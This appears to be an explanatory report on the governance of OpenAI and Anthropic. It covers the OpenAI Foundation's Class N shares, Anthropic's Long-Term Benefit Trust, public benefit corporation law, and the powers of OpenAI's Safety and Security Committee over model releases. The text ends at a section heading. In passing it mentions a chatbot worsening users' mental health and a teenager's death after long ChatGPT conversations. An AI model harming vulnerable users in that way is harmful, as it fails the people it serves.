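# The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as Owners Meant to Enforce AI Safety

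## Why two AI companies gave a mission-holder power over their boards

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence. Both have outside investors who expect a return. Each also has an unusual owner called a mission-holder, which has special voting rights over the board of directors and a legal duty to a stated public purpose rather than to financial return. OpenAI's mission-holder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a small body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Supporters hope that these owners will insist on safety when commercial pressure conflicts with it.

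### Boards, votes and money

Both companies come under Delaware law, and the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions put the business of every corporation under the management or direction of its board. In practice the board hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and leaves the daily work to managers. Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time, usually without giving a reason. As Anthropic pointed out when it announced the Trust in 2023, only shareholders have the right to elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. These default rules and pay practices push a board toward its shareholders' financial interests.

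An ordinary share combines an economic stake, which is a claim on part of the company's value and profits, with a control right, which is a legal power over its decisions, chiefly the vote for directors. Delaware lets a company separate the two in its charter, the document that sets out its basic rules. The charter can give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. The class can be a single share with no economic value, and its holder can still elect most of the board. The holder keeps this right even if the company issues new shares to others, which would dilute an ordinary owner's percentage stake.

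Founders have used this device for years to sell stock and keep the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cited data showing that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic, which joined the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, has five classes. The public can buy Class A, with one vote per share. Business partners including Amazon and Google hold Class N, which has the same claim on profits and almost no votes. The founders' share, a single share of Class F, gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits at all. The Trust's single Class T share elects a majority of the board. (The letters mean different things at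 the two companies. OpenAI's Class N shares are the ones that carry the power to appoint and remove directors, and only the Foundation holds them.)

So the separation of votes from money is common. What is rare is to hand the votes to somebody other than the founders.

### What a public benefit corporation may do, and need not

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximize long-term value for stockholders, and may serve other people's interests only so far as this helps the stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires PBC directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit that the charter names. Anthropic's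 charter names building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The mission of OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

A July 2026 case, *Drakes Landing*, illustrates how much room the balancing duty leaves directors. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. It accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that could raise their holding from about 25 percent of the company to about 85 percent, at $2.25 a share, down from $15.50 in the last funding round. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. When control of an ordinary corporation changes hands, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available. According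 to the law firm Cooley (2026), the judge held that this rule does not bind the directors of a PBC and dismissed the case. He relied on a safe harbor in the statute, under which a PBC director satisfies the duty to stockholders with any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, compared this to the business judgment rule, the principle that courts do not second-guess directors who act carefully and without a conflict of interest.

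The PBC form permits an AI company to spend on safety but does not require it to. If a board held back a new model for six months of testing and lost customers to a rival, its investors would have a hard time in court. A board that weighed the same test results and released the model the next morning would have the same protection.

The public can do little about a board that strikes the balance badly. Under the statute, directors do not owe their duty to pursue the public benefit to any member of the public. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter sets a stricter rule, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so a company can shield its directors from paying damages for it. A PBC must report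 on its public benefit every two years, but only to its stockholders.

Anthropic wrote that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form made it legal for directors to weigh the public interest but did not make them answer to anyone for doing so. Anthropic created the Trust to fix this, as a stockholder that would judge directors by the company's public purpose as well as its returns.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group's charter must also contain a mission-only clause. It requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. This is a much stronger instruction than the PBC statute's requirement to balance interests, but someone must still have the power and the will to hold directors to it.

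### How the two structures arose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and deploy its technology. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to any profits above a cap. According to *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from the news site Transformer, investors could keep profits only up to 100 times the value of their original holding. The cap would have taken effect only if OpenAI became extremely valuable, which is the future its mission is about.

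In September 2024, news outlets reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to remove the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise enough capital. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because state law requires them to protect charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. In 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI dropped the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

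The recapitalization that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 was a compromise. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, and the profit caps disappeared. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board and received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not publish the number of shares at the time of the deal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set out their conditions in a memorandum with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware.

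According to Transformer, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had argued that a fair bargain would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates who had opposed the original plan, still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. But its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan, mainly because of the mission-only clause and the Foundation's power to halt a model's release.

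Anthropic, by contrast, started in 2021 as a PBC with private investors. Its first investment documents already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. The company redesigned the idea with outside lawyers, and in 2023, at the close of its third major funding round, it amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave that stock to the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the Trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. It calls the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment", and a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

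Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Trust now chooses most of the board of a company that answers to public shareholders.

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company from the beginning, and two state officials stopped OpenAI from ending that control. Anthropic's founders and investors voluntarily gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power over the board, on terms they wrote themselves.

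### The case for a mission-holder, and the case against

The argument in favor begins with people who have no contract with a company but can be harmed by its mistakes. Unlike customers and suppliers, they cannot bargain over its terms or walk away. Economists call such harms externalities, and Anthropic argued that AI may create them on an unprecedented scale, from national security risks to "fundamental threats to humanity", before laws and social norms have caught up. Competition between the companies adds to the danger. A lab that spends an extra three months testing for dangerous abilities may lose customers, investors and researchers to a faster rival, so even managers who care about the risk feel pressure to cut the testing short. Ordinary shareholders add to that pressure. An owner with no money at stake and no duty to maximize returns could resist it and replace directors who gave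 in.

Supporters of this arrangement do not expect the owner to interfere often. Anthropic thought that public benefit and commercial success coincide in most daily decisions, and that the Trust would matter in extreme cases, for example by making sure that leaders check new models for catastrophic risks instead of putting market leadership above everything else. Much of the effect should also come without confrontation, since directors will keep in mind who can remove them when they make decisions.

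Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the Trust's first trustees. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and can require changes to a model or halt its release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over AI at 15 percent over the next three years, and wrote that the industry was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He thought a single developer could still improve matters a good deal on its own, including by slowing down, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. This limits what a mission-holder can achieve, because it can stop its own company but not that company's rivals.

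Neither body quite matches the ideal of an owner with no reason to care about profit. The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission, but the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), presented this as a strength because the nonprofit can give away more when the company does better. But holding back a profitable model would also leave less money for the Foundation's own grant programs. The Trust has no such conflict, since its share pays nothing. However, its legal purpose is to see that Anthropic balances the public benefit with stockholders' financial interests, so its trustees cannot simply disregard investors.

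Sceptics argue that formal powers give way to whoever supplies the money and the work. Their best-known example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman and had to take him back within days after employees and investors revolted. Investors can also influence a company through what they will pay for its stock, which matters to any company that needs capital. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's PBC duties could lead some investors to pay less. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He thought the Trust looked like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body".

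At OpenAI the doubts are mostly about board members and staffing. Transformer noted at the time of the recapitalization that the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group were virtually identical, and that their members largely deferred to Altman. This overlap makes it hard to see how one board could supervise the other. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the SSC's members are part-time. It also quoted Taylor's 2026 trial testimony, in which he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the commercial company as the part that "ensures safety".

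At the same trial, however, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback. Its power is therefore more than nominal. But the public does not know which models these were, what worried the committee, or whether the company would have waited anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the committee is a real check or a formality.

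The two mission-holders also have quite different powers, according to the California Attorney General's memorandum and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Delaware nonprofit corporation | Delaware purpose trust with five trustee seats |
| Special share | Class N shares of OpenAI Group | One Class T share of Anthropic |
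| Economic stake | 26% at the October 2025 recapitalization, plus a warrant | None |
| Board seats chosen | All | A majority |
| Direct power over releases | Yes, through the SSC | None among the powers Anthropic has described; the Trust acts through the directors it elects |

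## How the OpenAI Foundation elects and removes OpenAI's directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, as long as the Foundation keeps these shares, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. The Class N shares are separate from the ordinary stock that makes up the Foundation's 26 percent stake. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell all of its ordinary stock and still control OpenAI Group's board.

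### Who votes, and on what

The Foundation is a nonprofit with no shareholders, so its own directors decide how to use the Class N shares. At the recapitalization it had eight directors, all of whom except Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to both boards. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September, and according to the Foundation, he attends OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer. If nobody has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom make up OpenAI Group's board.

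The Foundation's board appoints and removes directors of OpenAI Group by vote. It does not have to call a shareholder meeting, and OpenAI says it can replace directors "at any time". Neither OpenAI's description nor the memorandum gives the number of votes needed. Delaware law requires a majority of the directors present at a meeting, unless a corporation's charter or bylaws set a higher threshold.

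Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, the charter also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. The vote would be hard to win. If the Foundation opposed it with 26 percent of the shares, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to support it, so Microsoft, with roughly 27 percent, could defeat it by abstaining. Even if the vote succeeded, the Foundation would fill the vacancy. Not For Private Gain still considered the removal power a real weakness, because investors could use it against directors they found too devoted to the mission, removing up to three a year on a board of nine.

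### What this means for the chief executive

OpenAI Group's board, rather than the Foundation directly, hires and fires OpenAI's chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* summarized an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Under the old structure, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive. Since October 2025, the bylaws have required two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. Schizer calculated that Altman needed the support of only two other directors to keep his job. The board had six non-employee directors at the time, and four of six is exactly two-thirds, so his calculation is right if the rule requires more than two-thirds. With Vélez and Vince there are eight, so a dismissal takes six votes and three directors can prevent it.

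A majority of the Foundation's board could still overrule OpenAI Group's board by replacing its directors. Suppose that Kolter, Christiano and four of the directors who sit on both boards want to dismiss Altman. They have six of the eleven votes at the Foundation, but only four of the eight votes that count at OpenAI Group, so a motion there would fail. As a majority of the Foundation's board, they could then remove the four OpenAI Group directors who support Altman and appoint people who agree with them, and the new board could dismiss him.

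Under the two-thirds rule, the Foundation keeps its control right, but a divided Foundation board would have to remove colleagues from the company's board before it could change the chief executive. Directors are much less likely to start a conflict that large.

### Six actions that need the Foundation's approval

Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists six actions that OpenAI Group may not take without the Foundation's prior written approval, as long as the Foundation holds Class N shares. Without these limits, OpenAI Group could undermine the Foundation's right to choose directors by changing the rules around that right.

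| Action by OpenAI Group | Way around the Foundation that the approval right blocks |
|---|---|
| Amending its corporate governance guidelines | Changing how the board works without touching the charter |
| Amending the charter article that contains the mission | Leaving the Foundation its votes but changing the purpose that directors must serve |
| Agreeing to or completing a "deemed liquidation event" (typically a merger or sale of control), or a sale of material assets | Moving the business into a company where Class N shares have no force |
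| Issuing more Class N shares | Giving another owner the same rights |
| Issuing or creating other stock that votes on the election of directors | Outvoting the Foundation with a new class of shares |
| Changing the charter or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | Rewriting the documents that give Class N its powers |

The second right protects more than the wording of a mission statement. Anyone who could redefine the mission could also empty the mission-only clause.

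The Foundation's right over new voting stock does not apply when OpenAI Group issues Class B shares to pay for an acquisition or authorizes additional Class B shares. These exceptions would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no vote connected with directors, so the shares probably carry one, most likely the vote to remove directors. If so, each company that OpenAI buys with Class B stock adds shareholders who could try to remove the Foundation's appointees.

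The Foundation's right to approve charter and bylaw changes covers only those that hurt it, as holder of the Class N shares, more than other shareholders. If OpenAI Group's board wanted to raise the vote needed to fire the chief executive from two-thirds to three-quarters, it could argue that the change did not need the Foundation's approval because it did not affect the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors. The Foundation would have to dispute that reading or replace the directors who adopted it.

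In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that OpenAI Group had taken any of the six actions without approval, and no amendment to the company's charter since the recapitalization. This is only weak evidence that the rights work, since the company may never have wanted to take any of those actions. The memorandum also doesn't require approvals to be published, so outsiders might not learn of one.

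### A merger that investors want and the Foundation opposes

Suppose a large technology company offers to buy OpenAI Group for much more than its last valuation. Microsoft, the other investors and the employees want to accept. The Foundation's board opposes the deal because it believes the buyer would take safety less seriously.

A Delaware merger ordinarily needs approval from the company's board and then from the holders of a majority of the shares. The investors cannot force OpenAI Group's board to approve a merger because they appoint no directors. The directors might favor one themselves, and outside safety and security matters, the balancing duty gives them wide discretion to accept it. If they favor the merger, the Foundation can replace them before they vote.

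If the directors sign the deal quickly, the investors can win the shareholder vote with their 74 percent. The company would still have broken its charter, because it needs the Foundation's written approval even to sign a merger agreement. The Foundation could ask a Delaware court to stop the merger.

The investors cannot delete the Foundation's approval right from the charter or create a new class of stock to outvote the Foundation, because both changes also need the Foundation's approval. The buyer could avoid a merger by purchasing shares directly from the investors and employees. If all of them sold, the buyer would own 74 percent of the company, enough to remove a third of the directors every year. But the Foundation would appoint their successors, so the buyer would have most of the profits but could not choose any directors.

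A license would be harder for the Foundation to stop. OpenAI Group could give the other company broad rights to use its models and let key researchers move there, without a merger or an obvious sale of assets. Whether this would need the Foundation's approval depends on the terms of the charter and related agreements. If it didn't need approval, the Foundation would again have to respond by replacing the directors, and it would have to do so before the researchers left.

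The Foundation can block a merger but cannot force one, even with a rival it considers safer, because its 26 percent stake would not carry the shareholder vote. This matters because the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and will start assisting it. The restructuring agreements commit OpenAI to publishing these principles and using them to carry out its mission. But as Not For Private Gain noted in 2025, the promise would bind the company only if it were in the legal charter, and it does not appear there.

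### The Foundation can give up its own control

The six approval rights protect the Foundation from other people, but the Foundation could still give up its own powers. Under the memorandum, whether to relinquish the Class N shares, "if ever, is in the control of" the Foundation's board. The Foundation can appoint directors and block mergers only while it holds those shares, so its board could end these powers with one decision.

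The Foundation's directors would have to justify surrendering the Class N shares as serving the mission. They must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens Class N. A simple surrender of the shares is not on the list of events that require notice, but it would probably count as a change of control. Most of the directors voting on the surrender would also sit on the board of the company it would release from the Foundation's control.

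### Stronger than the 2024 plan, weaker than the old structure

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. The new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. News reports in January 2025 put its stake at about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of the company depending on the valuation. If the other investors had wanted the merger described above, they could have outvoted the nonprofit.

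By May 2025 the plan had changed, and OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that the nonprofit's board had decided to "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise" and would also become a significant shareholder. Not For Private Gain replied that this was less than the nonprofit already had. The commercial company's existing operating agreement put the mission above everything else, a duty that directors of an ordinary PBC would not have. The final terms restored that duty for safety and security decisions and kept the ordinary balancing duty for the rest.

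Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the settlement offered stronger protection than the earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have made grants. But the nonprofit has much less power than it had from 2019 to 2025, when its board managed the commercial company and could decide any business question itself. Now it chooses the company's directors and has a direct say only over safety and security and the six listed actions. Not For Private Gain objected that the mission no longer comes first in areas such as lobbying, where it can also conflict with commercial interests.

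OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) once it existed. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI could keep it off the market if that was best for humanity. Both the promise and the exclusion are gone. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but acknowledged that such a restriction would be hard to reconcile with plans for a stock-market listing. The change is large in principle, because the promise covered the technology that the mission is about. The nonprofit's remaining influence over AGI comes through its directors and its safety committee, which can halt a release.

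Other critics think the Foundation has too much power over shareholders. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that the special voting rights would shield the company from the accountability that public companies owe their shareholders. He wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its assets given to new charities because he thought it had abandoned its mission long ago. Not For Private Gain raised the possibility that, if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power over the board would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a takeover bid by Musk.

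These objections are fairly easy to reconcile. Class N is very effective at keeping outsiders from taking over the board, whatever the Foundation's directors want to do with it. It protects the board equally whether or not the board would ever delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

### Whether control would survive a stock-market listing

OpenAI took its first formal step toward a stock market listing in mid-2026, when it submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It had not decided when to list, Wehner (2026) reported on 8 June in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. On 19 August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*). Three weeks later Altman ruled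 out 2026, saying that concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Altman also defended OpenAI's complicated structure in that interview, saying the mission could require choices that do not plainly benefit shareholders. This suggests he expects some form of nonprofit control to continue, but it does not commit him to keeping Class N as it is. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would both survive a listing. OpenAI is not known to have confirmed either.

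The Class N shares are the safer of the two. Companies often adopt a new charter when they list, but OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to cut back the Class N rights or to sell the public a new class of stock that votes on directors. A listing therefore cannot end the Foundation's control without its consent. The banks selling the stock might press the Foundation to agree by arguing that investors would pay more for a company whose board they could elect. Anthropic's record listing weakens that argument, because its investors accepted a board that they mostly do not elect.

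The safety committee's position is less certain because its right to approve decisions comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI had to give that contract to California's attorney general, and must do the same with any material amendment, but it has not published the text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the contract has an end date or a clause about a stock market listing.

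In July, EyesOnOpenAI, Bracy and Aguilar's coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, wrote to the SEC asking that OpenAI disclose the risks of its governance to investors. Bracy and Aguilar argued that the SEC should pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI does so. One of their complaints was that the company's charter gives the Foundation authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining them, so a buyer of the stock could not know how far that authority extends. A public prospectus should make this at least partly clear, because it must describe the rights of every class of stock and include the company's material contracts.

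## What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require

The Foundation can stop a dangerous model faster through its Safety and Security Committee, a small group of its own directors, than by replacing the company's directors.

### From advising to overseeing

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, as the company began training a new frontier model. The board gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), but the committee could not stop anything. Four directors led it, including its chair, Bret Taylor, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five senior employees also had seats, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The people who ran OpenAI's safety work were therefore helping to review it alongside Altman.

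That September the board changed the committee's members and powers. Altman left (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair of the four-director committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

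OpenAI's later descriptions differed on who held the power to delay. In a statement for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) assigned that power to the committee and did not mention the full board. Two months later, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities, let the committee review decisions but gave the board the power to reverse them.

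The restructuring agreements of October 2025 gave the committee this power, though Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed authority it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The Delaware Department of Justice also secured a commitment that the committee would stay in the nonprofit.

The recapitalization did change the legal basis for the committee's powers, though. Before it, the nonprofit's board managed the whole business and could strengthen or weaken the committee as it liked. Now OpenAI has promised two attorneys general that the committee will keep its powers. And because OpenAI Group has its own board, the Foundation needed a contract to give the committee authority over the company's actions.

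### Four powers

The memorandum with the California Attorney General sets out the committee's powers in paragraphs 9 to 11.

| Power | What it covers | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Reviewing the safety and security practices of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, in both developing and deploying models | A written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024 |
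| Approval | An "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security | A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group |
| Mitigation and halting | Requiring measures that reduce risk, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it | Authority that the committee already had, according to the memorandum |
| Attendance and information | The chair may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and receives the information that the board receives regularly, plus anything else it receives on AI safety and security | The memorandum |

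The committee's power to halt a release is unusually strong because it does not depend on OpenAI's own risk ratings. Those ratings cover only a few kinds of catastrophe, and the company can change what it requires at each level. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. If OpenAI's leaders decided a model met the lowered standard, the committee could still block its release.

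Kolter has described the power more modestly, as an ability to "request delays" until the company puts certain protections in place. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback, so it may never have needed to order a delay.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for these changes, though a change of control requires 21 days' notice. Removing the committee's power to halt releases would violate the memorandum, so the notice rule matters most for smaller changes, such as a new voting rule inside the committee.

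### What the mission-only clause removes from a decision

On questions of safety and security, the mission-only clause bars OpenAI Group's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest" except the mission. It also binds the committee's members when they act in that role.

Tests might leave real doubt about whether criminals could use a new model to attack hospitals. Settling the question might take three more months of work and cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the stockholders' loss against the danger to hospitals and reasonably choose either to release the model or to delay it. Under the mission-only clause, OpenAI's directors may not consider the stockholders' loss.

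The directors may still release the model. They could sincerely believe that it would do humanity more good than harm, or that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead. They could also argue that the $2 billion serves the mission because it would pay for safety research. The clause restricts only their motives, and they can often find a mission-based argument for the profitable choice.

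The Foundation's own wealth raises the same problem. In 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation's warrant, which pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer faster development and could bias the committee. The Foundation is a stockholder, so on a plain reading the clause forbids the committee from considering the warrant's value. But the Foundation spends its money on charity, so a committee member could treat larger future grants as part of the mission.

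The clause still constrains directors, who can no longer defend an early release by pointing to revenue. If they did so in their discussions, the records could become evidence against them. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require the committee to document its reasons for important decisions when it makes them. Without such records, it would be very hard to show that money had influenced a vote.

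### How far "safety and security issues" reach

The memorandum does not define the phrase that determines when directors must ignore profit and which of the company's actions need the committee's approval. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

A narrow reading would follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. On this reading, a chatbot that worsened some users' depression would be an ordinary product question, so OpenAI's directors could weigh the harm against the revenue and the committee would have no special say.

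Kolter reads the phrase much more broadly. He told O'Brien that the committee's work covered "the entire swath" of safety and security issues, from existential dangers to the effects of chatbots on mental health. At the time, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT were suing OpenAI for wrongful death. The memorandum does not settle whether he is right. It commits OpenAI to reducing risks to teenagers, but in a separate paragraph that does not mention the committee.

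Other decisions are harder to classify. A military contract affects security in one sense, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed its deal with the Pentagon. The share of computing power given to safety research greatly affects safety, but a finance chief would call it a budget decision. If OpenAI's managers classify a decision as commercial, it may never reach the committee.

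The memorandum helps the committee somewhat by applying the mission-only rule to "all actions and decisions" its members take in that role. Once the committee takes up a question, its members cannot treat it as partly a matter of profit. Not For Private Gain read this as part of the definition of safety and security issues. But the committee's right to take up a question, and then to impose its answer on the company, depends on the same undefined phrase. OpenAI could most naturally resolve this by publishing the text of the approval contract, which presumably says more.

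### One model's path to release

The Preparedness Framework sets two danger levels. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and wants to sell access to the public. Its staff first run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has already chosen a score that suggests the model may have reached a danger level. The staff test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker would also try to get around refusals, and they give it the best available tools. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.

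The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached High capability, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as having human experts try to misuse the model. It uses judgment and does not simply apply the scores.

If the advisory group rates the model High, staff write a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. The protections might include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts for signs of an attack, and limiting the strongest abilities to customers whose identity OpenAI has checked. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

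The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, and can reject the group's advice, accept the remaining risk or decide without the group. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. Its case is strong as far as the company's internal process goes. The policy promises that OpenAI will not deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, but one person makes the final judgment of what is sufficient.

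The committee is the main check on that person. Under the Framework, OpenAI must give it "visibility into processes", and the committee can review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders. If the committee thinks the monitoring of our hypothetical model is too weak, the memorandum lets it demand better monitoring or stop the release.

### Where the committee must act and where it may

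The company has most of the duties in this process. Staff must test every model that the Framework covers, and leaders must brief the committee on major releases. The committee may ask for more information, require safeguards or halt the release. Its members owe duties of loyalty and care to the mission, so they could not properly ignore a danger they knew about. But neither the Framework nor the memorandum clearly requires them to vote on each model before its release.

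The approval contract could affect how much power the committee has over releases. It may require OpenAI Group to get the committee's consent before releasing a model, or it may only let the committee object, in which case a model could be released because the committee did not act in time. The phrase "effective approval right" fits either arrangement. The memorandum also requires the right to be consistent with practice before the recapitalization, but the public knows that practice only from OpenAI's short descriptions.

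Kolter's trial testimony is the best evidence that releases do wait for the committee. Besides the two formal requests for delay, he recalled many times when the committee asked for more data "prior to final review" and so delayed the model. That suggests a regular review before release, at least for important models. It does not show whether the company must wait or does so by habit, and a habit would be easier to drop in a close race with a rival.

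It is also unclear whether the committee must approve changes to the rules themselves. In 2024 OpenAI promised a single safety framework for model launches, which the committee would approve. Under the 2025 Framework, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, as they do for a model. The committee could presumably object, but the Framework does not give it a vote. This matters now because OpenAI was rewriting the Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

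### Two unpublished documents

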